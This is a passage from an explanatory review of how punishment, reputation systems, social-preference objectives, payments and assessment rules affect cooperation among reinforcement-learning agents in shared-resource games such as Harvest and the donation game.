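Agents may also punish to take a rival's apples rather than to discourage over-harvesting. In the earlier Harvest example, an agent gives up 0.5 apples to remove a rival with the beam for 25 steps. If the two are alone in a patch, the attacker can take all 2.5 apples that the rival would have picked, for a net gain of 2. It has much the same reason to remove a careful harvester as a reckless one, so the rival cannot avoid the beam by holding back.

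In a 2017 experiment by Perolat and colleagues, agents learned to use a beam that put rivals in time-out, because it removed them from the competition. Agents therefore had a selfish reason to punish, but the time-outs gave them no incentive for restraint, since the agents could not single out past over-harvesters.

In Sasaki and Uchida's exclusion model, removing any member from the division leaves larger shares for the rest, but the main model assumes that excluders target only free riders. In preliminary simulations, agents that also excluded cooperators did worse than the other cooperative types, though this may not be true of every shared resource.

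A reputation system can help by penalizing attacks on well-behaved agents. In Wu's version of Harvest, an agent damages its own reputation if it fires at an agent in good standing, but faces no penalty for firing at one with a bad reputation. Wu measures how well this works by the share of hits that land on agents with negative reputations. That share was lowest without reputation and highest when every agent's opinions reached the whole population. But Wu also adds reputation to each agent's reward, so the result does not show that the threat of time-outs alone would be enough.

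### Simulations that combine punishment with reputation

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) tested whether a good reputation can make up for what agents lose by punishing others. Groups of five reinforcement learners played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could then punish one another. Each agent had an accurate reputation score that everyone could see. The score rose by 1 for cooperating and by 2 for punishing a defector, and fell by 1 for defecting and by 3 for punishing a cooperator. In some versions, agents also used these scores to choose their partners.

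Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3. In the first version, an agent that punished a defector got 7 back, for a net loss of 3. No population learned to punish or settled on cooperation, even with reputation and partner choice. Agents could improve their reputations just by cooperating, which may be why the extra reputation points for punishing did not make up for the loss. In the second version, the punisher got 12 back, for a net gain of 2, and every population learned to cooperate.

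Punishment was profitable in the second version, as it was in the 2017 Harvest, but only when the target had defected. An agent that punished a cooperator still lost 10 and gained nothing. The reward thus gave agents a reason to cooperate as well as to punish, but something had to identify defectors correctly and deliver it.

The groups differed in who did the punishing. When agents could punish only their own partners, they at first punished cooperators, and cooperation rose sharply only after about 350 of the 2,000 episodes. When outsiders did the punishing, cooperation rose sooner and settled at a higher level, but the agents never completely stopped punishing cooperators. The groups with both kinds of punishment cooperated the most but earned the least, because they had twice as many opportunities to make mistakes that reduced their earnings. High cooperation is therefore not enough to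 show that a punishment system is worth having.

Some evidence suggests that a better reputation can partly compensate punishers for what they give up to punish. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), language-model agents could punish people who had treated a third party badly. Their rate of punishment dropped by 16 percent when the decision was private. These agents were built to reproduce human behavior, so the result is weak evidence about how agents that learn only from their own rewards would behave.

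In theory, a reputation system can by itself make punishing worthwhile, by giving a bad reputation to anyone who fails to punish. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) adds a third option to the donation game, in which a player gives up α to reduce the other's payoff by β. Players help partners whose reputations are good or unknown and must punish those whose reputations are bad. Helping gives the recipient *b* and takes *c* from the helper. If players can identify a partner's reputation with probability *q*, cooperation is stable when *q*(*b* + β) exceeds both *c* and α. Without punishment, the condition is *qb* > *c*. If *b* is 2, *c* is 1, β is 2 and α is 0.5, adding punishment lowers the threshold for *q* from 50 percent to 25 percent.

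Whether this makes the players better off depends on the kind of error. Kim and Murase found that punishment helps when reputations fade or observers miss some defections, because players still cooperate and rarely punish anyone. It does harm when observers often misjudge good players, or when players often fail to help by accident. Players then punish so often that they can end up worse off than if everyone had always defected. Witnesses in Harvest have many chances to misjudge, since they may find a bare patch without having seen who stripped it. Under Wu's rules, a witness that sees no apples marks down every agent in view, including any that had harvested sparingly.

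## How reputation differs from changing agents' objectives

A designer who wants agents to conserve a shared resource can change the information they see, the payoffs they receive from the environment, the objective they learn to maximize, or the way they learn. A reputation system in the strict sense changes only the information. Many systems called reputation systems also change something else, so cooperation among their agents does not by itself show that the reputation information was responsible.

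| What the designer changes | Example | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A public record of each agent's harvests | If the designer hides the record and lets the agents go on learning, cooperation fades. |
| Payments | A fine that over-harvesters pay to other users | Agents end up with different amounts of apples or money for the same actions. |
| Objective | A penalty for earning more than others | The number an agent learns to maximize differs from what the environment paid it. |
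| Learning rule | More random trials for agents in bad standing | Payments and objective stay the same, but the agent explores or updates its policy differently. |

The test for information has to let agents keep learning after the record is removed. Otherwise, an agent may go on cooperating only because it has not yet learned to stop. Another check is to keep the record but make all the other agents ignore it. If an agent still protects its standing after further learning, its reward must depend directly on that standing.

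Information that doesn't describe anyone's conduct can also help agents cooperate. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) gave agents harvesting a common-pool resource a shared signal, which they could use to develop conventions about who harvests when. The signal carried no information about past behavior, so this was not a reputation system. Each agent otherwise knew only its own past actions and rewards, and the researchers did not change the reward scheme or the learning algorithm. With the signal, the range of conditions in which the agents could sustain the resource was 46 percent wider on average.

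### Objectives that include other agents

The usual way to change an agent's objective is to add a social term to its reward. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) write this as *uᵢ* = *rᵢ* + *Fᵢ*, where *rᵢ* is agent *i*'s reward from the environment and *Fᵢ* depends on how all the agents are doing. Because apples arrive one at a time, a single step shows little about who is ahead, so the social term uses a running total *e* of each agent's rewards, in which older rewards count for less.

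The simplest social term is benevolence, which adds the other agents' average running total multiplied by a weight. Inequity aversion instead penalizes differences. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it in 1999, and Edward Hughes and colleagues gave it to reinforcement learners in 2018. For a group of *N* agents,

*Fᵢ* = −(α/(*N* − 1)) Σⱼ max(*eⱼ* − *eᵢ*, 0) − (β/(*N* − 1)) Σⱼ max(*eᵢ* − *eⱼ*, 0).

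Here α is the weight on being behind and β the weight on being ahead. Suppose α is 1, β is 0.5, and an agent has a running total of 4 while two others have 10 and 2. The agent loses 3 for being 6 behind one and 0.5 for being 2 ahead of the other. Aversion to being ahead encourages agents to share work that benefits everyone, and aversion to being behind gives them a reason to punish those who take more.

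Social value orientation, a concept from psychology, describes how an agent would like rewards to be divided between itself and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express the division as an angle, θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward). If an agent earns 10 and the others average 2, the angle is about 11 degrees. If everyone earns the same, it is 45 degrees. Each agent has a target angle and maximizes

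*Uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − *w* × |target angle − θ|,

where *w* sets how much the target matters. A target of 0 degrees describes a selfish agent, and a target of 90 degrees describes an altruist, which escapes the penalty only when all the reward goes to others.

McKee and colleagues tested these agents in a version of Harvest with separate apple patches, each of which dies when an agent takes its last apple. Selfish populations collected about 588 in total, populations with a 45-degree target about 666, and altruistic populations about 1,553, but the altruists' rewards were concentrated in a small part of the population. The comparison may favor altruists somewhat, since McKee and colleagues chose the value of *w* that worked best for them.

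An objective can refer to the resource instead of to other agents. Dougherty and colleagues describe a design by Zhu and Kirley in which each agent maximizes a weighted combination of its own wealth (the value of its harvest minus the cost of the effort) and a measure of whether the resource is being depleted. With a weight *w* on wealth, this can be written as

*w* × wealth + (1 − *w*) × sustainability.

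If an extra fish adds 1 to an agent's wealth and lowers the sustainability measure by 2, taking it is worthwhile only when *w*, the agent's weight on wealth, is above two-thirds. An agent with a lower weight leaves the fish even if nobody is watching, and even if a neighbor is about to catch it.

### Imitating how nice others are

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, changed the objectives of some agents but not others. Their "innovators" maximize only what the environment pays. Their "imitators" also receive an intrinsic reward for being as nice as an innovator:

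intrinsic reward = −(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)².

An action's niceness is how much it raises another agent's expected future rewards. A neural network estimates this by comparing the imitator's expected rewards before and after the innovator's action. An agent's overall niceness is the sum of the niceness of its actions, with recent ones counting for more. The researchers also tried a handwritten measure for Harvest, which scores each apple an agent eats by the number of apples close to it, up to three. Taking an apple from a full patch therefore scores better than taking the last one.

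In groups of five selfish agents, the average apple was eaten only a tenth of the way through the episode. Groups with one innovator and several imitators harvested more sustainably and collected more in total. The innovator learned to hold back because the imitators soon copied any greedy behavior, which left less for everyone, including the innovator. The handwritten measure produced better results than the learned one, and did so sooner.

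### Current results in Harvest

Most social preferences require each agent to know what the others earn. A simulation can supply those numbers, but real agents rarely reveal them. Mohamed and colleagues avoid this requirement by having each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. During training, the agent applies the learned predictor to other agents' experiences to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

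They can use these estimates in two ways. One is to add a social term to the reward, which changes the objective. The other is to leave the reward alone and have each policy update reinforce actions more strongly when they help others. By the tests above, this changes the learning rule.

Seven agents then played a version of Harvest in which firing the beam lowers the attacker's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. The results are averages over eight training runs.

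| Agents | Total return | Return of the poorest agent | Average step at which apples are eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 211 | 28 | 46 |
| Benevolent, knowing others' rewards | 657 | 0.6 | 195 |
| Social value orientation, knowing others' rewards | 744 | 3 | 349 |
| Inequity-averse, knowing others' rewards | −1,935 | −771 | 88 |
| Benevolent, using estimates in the policy update | 416 | 8.5 | 195 |
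| Selfish, with own reward rescaled | 302 | 31 | 108 |

Agents with a social value orientation collected about three and a half times as many apples as selfish agents, but one agent got almost all the extra. The poorest agent did much worse than it would have in a selfish group. Benevolent agents without access to others' rewards still collected roughly twice as many apples as selfish agents.

The last row is a control in which agents had no information about the others. Rescaling their own rewards raised the total by 91, almost half the gain the benevolent agents achieved with estimates. Some of the improvement in such experiments may therefore have little to do with concern for others.

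Inequity aversion did badly because agents that were behind had a reason to fire at those that were ahead. Results varied widely between runs, so a few especially violent ones may account for much of the poor average. When the agents used estimated rather than true rewards, the best inequity-averse version had a weaker penalty for being behind. It kept harvesting and had a return of 271.

### Changing what agents are paid

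Payments can make restraint profitable without changing what agents try to maximize. In the lake example, over-fishing leaves the greedy fisher with 26 tons after two months and the other four with 16 each. If everyone holds back and the other four each give the greedy fisher 2 of their 20 tons, the greedy fisher ends up with 28 tons and the others with 18 each, so everyone does better than with over-fishing.

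But a gift is itself a kind of donation. Once the fifth fisher has held back, a selfish neighbor gains nothing that month by handing over the 2 tons. Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup studied gifts between reinforcement learners in 2020. In the same year, Jiachen Yang and colleagues proposed agents that learn what incentives to offer by considering how an incentive will change the recipient's later behavior. This gives a selfish agent a reason to offer one, provided that the recipient learns from it and the two continue to share the resource.

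A binding contract removes the need to trust the payer. Suppose all five fishers agree in advance that anyone who takes more than 10 tons in a month owes each of the others 2 tons. The greedy fisher then pays 8 tons and keeps 18, which is less than the 20 tons he would get from restraint. If the threat works, nobody over-fishes and nobody has to pay. Andreas Haupt and colleagues have studied such formal contracts between learning agents. These contracts still require evidence of who over-fished, a way to collect the fine and the agreement of everyone on the lake.

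The allocators discussed earlier also change payments. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), players receive shares of a common pool in each round and choose how much to give back. A trained allocator sets the shares to maximize the total that players keep over the whole game.

In a simulation, whether a reward changes an agent's payoffs or its objective depends on where the reward comes from. If one agent gives another some apples it has picked, the environment's payoffs change, but if the designer adds extra reward whenever one agent approves of another, the approved agent's objective changes.

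### When standing becomes part of the reward

*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), which adapts Yang's training procedure to agents that rate one another. In the paper's simulation, 400 agents on a grid each played a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbors. Each agent had one network for choosing whether to cooperate and another for rating its neighbors between 0 and 1. The rating network learned to give ratings that led neighbors to treat the agent better, and it was penalized for disagreeing with other raters.

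An agent's standing ξ is a running average of the ratings it receives. Its training reward is

[β + (1 − β)ξ] × *r*,

where *r* is its payoff from the games. If β is 1, ratings have no effect on the reward. If β is 0.5, payoffs count in full for an agent with perfect standing and half as much for one with the worst standing.

An idealized example shows how this encourages cooperation. Suppose neighbors immediately rate cooperators 1 and defectors 0, and β is 0.5. Without the multiplier, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, mutual defection gives each 0, a lone defector gets 1.3 and a lone cooperator gets −0.3. With it, an agent whose neighbor cooperates gets 1 for cooperating but only 0.65 for defecting. If the neighbor defects, the agent still gets −0.3 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The multiplier turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where an agent does better by cooperating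 if its neighbor cooperates.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this reward penalizes exploited agents more when they have good reputations. Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit of payoff to help a partner that gives nothing back. With β at 0.5, the agent's training reward is −1 with a perfect reputation (ξ = 1), but only −0.5 with the worst possible reputation (ξ = 0). Agents often meet unhelpful partners early in training, before any norm has formed, so those with good reputations get the strongest signal to stop helping.

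The objection is correct about unreturned help, but the multiplier also increases gains. If the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1, mutual help is worth 2 to an agent with perfect standing and 1 to an agent with the worst standing. The reward therefore reinforces cooperation where it is common and discourages it where it is rare. Song and colleagues found that LR2 struggled in harsher donation games. They compared it with their own method, which learns from environmental rewards alone, in a mild game where the benefit was five times the cost.

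LR2 did well in Ren and colleagues' main experiments. The table shows the share of cooperative actions after training in two versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Lone defector gets 1.1, lone cooperator −0.1 | Lone defector gets 1.3, lone cooperator −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 0% | 0% |
| Agents see ratings, but rewards don't depend on them | 95% | 0% |
| LR2 | 100% | 98% |

Information alone was almost enough to sustain cooperation in the milder game but useless in the harsher one. The 98 percent figure therefore supports rewarding good standing rather than publishing a record.

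Further tests showed that LR2 is sensitive to its settings. With the lone defector's payoff at 1.3, cooperation was 98 percent when β was 0.5, 82 percent at 0.6 and 15 percent at 0.7. Cooperation fell from 82 to 1 percent when each agent had eight neighbors instead of four. It fell from 82 to 35 percent when 10 percent of the agents optimized only their game payoffs, and disappeared when 30 percent did.

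LR2 makes a good reputation valuable to an agent even if no neighbor acts on it. Wu's reputation bonus in Harvest does the same, as does the reputation motive that Kevin McKee and colleagues used in a model of human groups.

### When reputation changes how agents learn

Reputation can also influence learning without affecting rewards. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, used it to set how often an agent tries a random action. The exploration rate is

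ε = ε₀^(1 + tanh[η(*R* − *R̄*)/(*R*max − *R*min)]),

where ε₀ is the baseline rate, *R* is the agent's reputation, *R̄* is its neighbors' average and η controls the strength and direction of the effect. With a baseline of 2 percent, η at 1 and a 100-point scale, an agent 50 points below its neighbors explores about 12 percent of the time. An agent 50 points above them explores about 0.3 percent of the time. Agents with bad reputations thus get more chances to discover cooperation, while those with good reputations make fewer accidental defections.

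The agents in this model base each choice on their own previous action, so they cannot single out partners with bad records. In the main experiments, reputation also counted toward the reward. When Li and colleagues removed it from the reward, adaptive exploration still produced more cooperation than a fixed exploration rate, so changing the learning rule increased cooperation by itself. But cooperation was much higher when reputation was part of the reward.

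A model by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, is harder to classify. They describe reputation as information that changes how agents learn and leaves the game's payoffs alone. But each agent learns from

(1 − *R̄*) × own payoff + *R̄* × neighbors' average payoff,

where *R̄* is its neighbors' average reputation on a scale from 0 to 1. By the test above, this changes the objective, because an agent surrounded by reputable neighbors is no longer self-interested. Zhao and colleagues themselves note that reputation modifies the reward signal.

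In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own average payoff by *b* and raises its four neighbors' average payoff by (1 + *b*)/4. By the formula, cooperating is worthwhile when *R̄*(1 + *b*)/4 > (1 − *R̄*)*b*, or *R̄* > 4*b*/(1 + 5*b*). If *b* is 0.4, the neighbors' average reputation has to exceed about 0.53. In simulations with 10,000 agents, the population could reach full cooperation when *b* was at most 0.42. At 0.47, some runs ended with about 80 percent cooperation and others with none, depending on the random starting conditions.

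### Control over agents or information about them

Changing objectives works best when one designer controls every agent. If only four of five fishers have a sustainability objective, the fifth can take 20 tons and let the others rebuild the stock. Eccles and colleagues similarly note that selfish learners can free-ride on agents that learn from the group's total reward. Discriminators are less exposed to free riders. Even when one designer controls every agent, the outcome can be unfair, as it was for the poorest agents in Mohamed and colleagues' benevolent groups.

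The main advantage of changing objectives is that agents may need no monitoring after training. Mohamed and colleagues' agents use information about each other's experiences during training, but afterwards each acts only on what it sees. As in the 2017 Harvest, the agents can't tell one another apart, which would rule out a reputation system. Benevolent agents still greatly increased the harvest.

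Reputation is more suitable than changing agents' objectives when the agents have different owners, such as fishing companies or the makers of competing software. Nobody has to persuade the owners to adopt a new objective or reveal the one they have. But reputation works only if every step works, from observing a harvest to responding to the record, and if agents cannot escape a bad record by returning under another name.

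A designer who controls only some of the agents can make those agents responsive and leave the rest selfish. Eccles and colleagues did this, calling the responsive agents imitators and the selfish ones innovators. They used Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if agents spend time cleaning a river, to test what happens without the imitators' responses. They took an innovator that had learned to clean alongside four imitators and let several copies of it continue learning together without any imitators. The copies soon cleaned less, and the group's total reward fell.

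## Rules for judging past conduct and ways of sharing the verdict

Agents can act on each other's records only if someone has turned past actions into verdicts. In the donation game, an assessment rule can be a small table that gives the donor's new standing, depending on what the donor did and on the recipient's standing. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016), in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, compared the rules of this kind and singled out four:

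| Donor's action | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

The rules differ only in how they treat conduct toward bad recipients. To see why this matters, suppose Ana, Ben, Carl, Dina and Eva all start in good standing. Ben never helps, Eva always does, and Carl and Dina are discriminators. Each donor ends up with the following standing:

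| Encounter | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben refuses Ana | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Carl refuses Ben | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Dina meets Carl | Refuses, bad | Helps, good | Helps, good | Refuses, bad |
| Eva helps Ben | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |

Image scoring ignores Carl's reason for refusing, so he loses his good standing. Dina then refuses to help him and loses hers too. The same thing happens under shunning.

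Suppose everyone is a discriminator and sees the same record. If 2 percent of attempts to help fail and 2 percent of verdicts are wrong, about 96 percent of agents are in good standing in the long run under simple standing or stern judging. Under image scoring or shunning, the errors accumulate and leave only about 34 percent in good standing.

In simulations of small populations, Santos and colleagues found that stern judging led to the most cooperation at every population size. Simple standing did about as well only in larger populations. Unlike stern judging, it lets people who help everyone keep their good standing, so they can become common, and defectors can then exploit them. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) attributes the success of stern judging to its clarity. Every encounter offers one good move and one bad one, and a single good move restores a lost reputation.

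### The leading eight

More elaborate rules also consider the donor's own standing. There are 256 such rules and 16 ways for agents to act on them, which makes 4,096 combinations. In 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight that sustain cooperation especially well, now known as the "leading eight". These are the rules that Geng and colleagues tested with reinforcement learners. They have three things in common:

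- Anyone who helps a good recipient gets a good reputation.
- Anyone who refuses a good recipient gets a bad one.
- A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good.

The rules differ on three remaining cases: a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps one, and a bad donor who refuses one. Each case can be judged good or bad, which gives eight rules. They include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning, because those penalize justified refusal.

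Other combinations can sustain some cooperation. In *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 25 stable combinations when the benefit was 1.5 times the cost and 2 percent of actions and verdicts went wrong. But only the leading eight gave agents more than 90 percent of the payoff from full cooperation.

### Judging conduct in a group

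In a group, an action affects several people, some of whom may be in good standing and others in bad. Wei, Wang and colleagues studied this problem in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), using a game in which three players each decide whether to put 1 into a pot. The pot grows by a factor *R*, between 1 and 3, and the players share it equally whether or not they contributed.

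The researchers checked all 262,144 combinations of an assessment rule and a strategy. With error rates of 2 percent, cooperation was stable in 656 of them when *R* was 2, but in only 128 when *R* was 1.1. Those 128 follow a principle the paper calls "all good, help; one bad, halt". If both of the other players are good, contributing earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one. If exactly one is bad, a good player should refuse, and refusing keeps its reputation good.

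Refusing to contribute when a group has one bad player removes the advantage of free riding, though the other good player loses out too. In a cooperative population, a rare free rider will usually meet two good players. If *R* is 2 and both contribute, the free rider gets 1.33, more than the 1 that each player gets when all three contribute. If both refuse, the free rider gets nothing. Groups with two bad players are so rare in such a population that the rule's response to them hardly matters. The principle also held in groups of four.

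The paper describes the principle as necessary and sufficient for cooperation, but this needs qualifying, because another 528 combinations were stable when *R* was 2. The principle picks out those that preserve nearly all the gains from cooperation and remain stable when contributing barely pays. For small error rates, the share of the gains that players lose is roughly

3 × (rate of failed contributions) + 2 × (rate of false bad verdicts).

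At 2 percent each, this is about 10 percent. False good verdicts don't appear in the formula, but they make free riding slightly more attractive. *R* has to exceed about 1.01 under the most robust of the 128 combinations, and about 1.09 under the least robust, to keep out players who never contribute.

Twelve of the 128 also have a tipping point. If enough players start in good standing, the population settles into cooperation, but if too few do, almost everyone ends up with a bad reputation and stays there. This happens when bad players can redeem themselves only in groups with good ones. Under the strictest rules, a bad player has to contribute in a group where both others are good. When 90 percent of the population is good, 81 percent of groups offer that chance, but when 10 percent is good, only 1 percent do. The tipping point appeared only when false bad verdicts were far more common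 than false good ones. In one series of tests, it did not appear at ratios of 20 to 1 or lower.

Wei and colleagues then asked two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge actions in the three-player game. They gave each model each case 50 times and called the actions X and Y, so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not influence the answers. When given only a description of the game, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing almost regardless of anyone's reputation, which is close to image scoring.

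When the researchers described the leading eight or explained that the aim was to deter free riding, the models more often approved of refusing to contribute alongside two bad players. But they seldom approved when only one was bad, the case that matters most for stability. The prompts asked whether an action was acceptable, so the answers show how these models (since replaced by newer ones) judge by default, not whether a model could apply the group rule if told to.

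The group rule also works poorly for harvesting, because fishers who respond to one person's overfishing by overfishing too can ruin the stock. It is better suited to shared work that supports the resource, such as clearing an irrigation canal.

### What counts as over-harvesting

A donor in the donation game either helps or doesn't, but in a fishery everyone takes something, and whether a catch is excessive depends on the stock and on what the others take. In the lake example, catches of 10 tons each are sustainable when the lake is full, but if the stock has fallen to 60 tons, the same catches leave only 10 tons, which grow back to 20.

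An observer could score agents by counting how much each one takes. In Harvest, this would give a bad score to an agent that picks 30 apples from a dense patch but always leaves enough for quick regrowth, and a good score to one that picks only two apples, even if they were the last two in their patch.

Measuring the damage to regrowth seems fairer, but it is hard to divide the blame. Suppose an empty spot has five apples nearby and five agents take one each. With the 2017 regrowth rates, the results are:

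| Agent | Apples nearby, before and after | Chance of regrowth per step, before and after | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 4 | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second | 4, 3 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0 |
| Third | 3, 2 | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Fourth | 2, 1 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0 |
| Fifth | 1, 0 | 0.01, 0 | 0.01 |

The second and fourth agents appear harmless, and the fifth gets only a mild score for ending regrowth altogether. A score based on long-term losses would put most of the blame on the fifth agent, although it took no more than the others. That agent may not have had a real choice if a rival was about to take the last apple anyway.

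A third option is to score aggression, which is easier to see. But in the 2017 experiment where only one agent had a working beam, an aggression score would have given that agent the worst reputation, even though it was the only one that harvested its territory sustainably.

Wu's rules for Harvest judge agents on both damage and aggression. An agent gets a bad mark for eating one of the last two apples in an observer's view, and a good mark for standing next to one without eating it. Observers see only five squares in each direction, so an observer at the edge of a full orchard may see only two apples and give a bad mark even though eating one does no harm. An agent can also earn good marks by lingering beside a scarce apple, while an agent that never lets a patch run low gets no chance to earn them.

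Judging conduct is much easier when users have already agreed on what each may take. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* draws on a survey in which more than 22,000 people in 57 societies watched an animation of four triangles sharing a pile of circles. The triangles took turns collecting one circle each, until one grabbed all the rest. Viewers could see who had broken the pattern without knowing how a resource regrows. A quota or a rota gives observers a similar standard, although users have to revise it when the stock changes.

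### When observers disagree

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone shares the same verdicts. In many groups, though, people form their own opinions from what they happen to see, and a single mistake can then set off a chain of disagreements.

Under stern judging, a single mistake can lead people to disagree about who is good, even if everyone follows the rule. Suppose everyone is in good standing, but Ana mistakes Ben's help for a refusal and decides that he is bad. If Carl then helps Ben, Ana judges Carl bad too, for helping a bad person. If Ana refuses to help Ben, everyone else judges her bad for refusing to help a good person. They start refusing to help her, and Ana, who still considers herself good, concludes that they are bad.

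Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, calculated how well each of the leading eight recovers from one such error. With stern judging in a group of *N*, the chance that everyone returns to good terms is 1 − 1/*N*. Recovery takes

*N* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*) − *N*

encounters on average. For 50 people, that is a 98 percent chance and about 175 encounters. Simple standing always recovers and needs only about 50, because Ben can restore his reputation with Ana by helping anyone at all.

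These figures assume that nobody makes another mistake in the meantime. But in the main simulations, bystanders saw 90 percent of encounters and observers misread 5 percent of what they saw. In a group of 50, this produces more than two misreadings per encounter, or nearly 400 in the time stern judging takes to recover from one. Opinions under stern judging eventually became random, so a good reputation was unrelated to a person's conduct.

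Hilbe and colleagues also let each of the eight strategies compete with unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors when the benefit of helping was five times its cost. Stern judging practically disappeared. Simple standing did too, despite its quick recovery, because defectors could earn good reputations by refusing to help each other.

The most successful strategy was consistent standing, which resembles stern judging except that two people in bad standing should help each other. Populations used it 89 percent of the time. Even then, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65 percent when the researchers varied the benefits, the error rate and how much people could observe. The leading eight's success therefore depends heavily on people agreeing about who is good.

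### How much gossip restores agreement

People can reduce their disagreements by talking. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, modeled two ways of doing this between periods of observation. In the first, everyone adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen peer about each other person, and repeats this for *T* rounds. In a population of *N*, the share of pairs who disagree about someone shrinks by a factor of e^(−τ), where τ = *T*/*N*. In the second, everyone has a probability *Q* of adopting the opinion of a single shared source. Disagreement then shrinks by a factor of 1 − *Q*², since two people are sure to agree only if both consulted the source. The two methods have the same effect when

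τ = −ln(1 − *Q*²).

Private opinions and a fully public record are the two extremes of this model. With stern judging, a benefit five times the cost, and error rates of 2 percent for both actions and judgments, its equations give the following results for a population of 100 discriminators:

| Rounds of gossip | Equivalent chance of consulting the source | Good opinions, as a share of all opinions |
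|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 12 | 33% | 56% |
| 40 | 57% | 70% |
| 100 | 80% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 96% |

Twelve rounds are about the minimum that prevents defectors from spreading. If the benefit is only twice the cost, the minimum rises to about 34 rounds, or a 54 percent chance of consulting the source. Even after 12 rounds, discriminators still consider each other bad 44 percent of the time and therefore refuse to help. Getting most members of a group to cooperate most of the time thus takes far more gossip than just keeping defectors out.

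A shared record also takes much less work. Twelve rounds among 100 people involve about 1,200 exchanges of opinion about each person, whereas a one-in-three chance of consulting a common source involves about 33 consultations. The case for a shared source is even stronger for computer agents, which can all read the same file.

Word of mouth has another disadvantage, because people can garble a message each time they pass it on. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that with such errors, groups need more gossip to sustain cooperation, and even unlimited gossip no longer matches an accurate public record. A tendency to report bad people as good reduced the amount of gossip needed under stern judging, while a slight tendency in the other direction could increase it. (Deliberate lies raise further problems, which online ratings illustrate.)

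Agents who all copy one source will agree, but they also copy its mistakes. A designer can reduce this risk by collecting several independent observations before publishing a verdict. If three observers each err 2 percent of the time, their majority errs only about 0.1 percent of the time. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, studied institutions that publish verdicts this way and found that the right combination of size and strictness could make cooperation under any of the four basic rules at least as common as under standard stern judging. Getting three witnesses to the same act may be difficult in Harvest, where agents see only part of the map.

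### Transparency and the case for forgetting

A public record prevents disagreements from multiplying, but each false verdict does more harm. In a group of 50, Ben initially loses the help of one potential partner if one person wrongly thinks badly of him, but he loses the help of all 49 if the public record wrongly rates him as bad.

How long a false bad mark lasts depends on the rule. Under stern judging, the agent's next correct action clears it with everybody. If bad marks are permanent and 1 percent of encounters produce a false one, half of all honest agents will have a bad record after 69 encounters. Counting only the last ten encounters would reduce that share to about 10 percent at any time.

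Permanent records often add little useful deterrence. In the earlier donation example, an agent gains 1 by refusing once. If everyone sees the record, it loses 4.5 by going without help in the next round alone. It would lose 45 if excluded for life, and an innocent agent wrongly excluded would lose just as much.

Agents have to remember an offense for longer when the temptation to commit it is greater. Suppose the Harvest agent from the earlier time-out example can gain five extra apples by stripping a patch. Even if exclusion were certain and immediate, the agent would have to miss about 69 steps to lose as much as it gained. That is nearly three time-outs of 25 steps, so other agents would have to remember the offense at least until the third time-out.

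Forgiveness can also depend on how much evidence there is. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) studied people who judge others on several actions instead of one. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, reports that a method the researchers call "look twice, forgive once" was enough to sustain cooperation without requiring everyone to share the same opinions. If observers misread 5 percent of actions, independently each time, a person who always does the right thing looks bad on both occasions only 0.25 percent of the time. But a person who always does the wrong thing looks good at least once almost 10 percent of the time, instead of 5 percent. Graded scores can also soften the effect of a single mistake. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani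 and colleagues (2023) found that such scores can keep cooperation stable when opinions are private.

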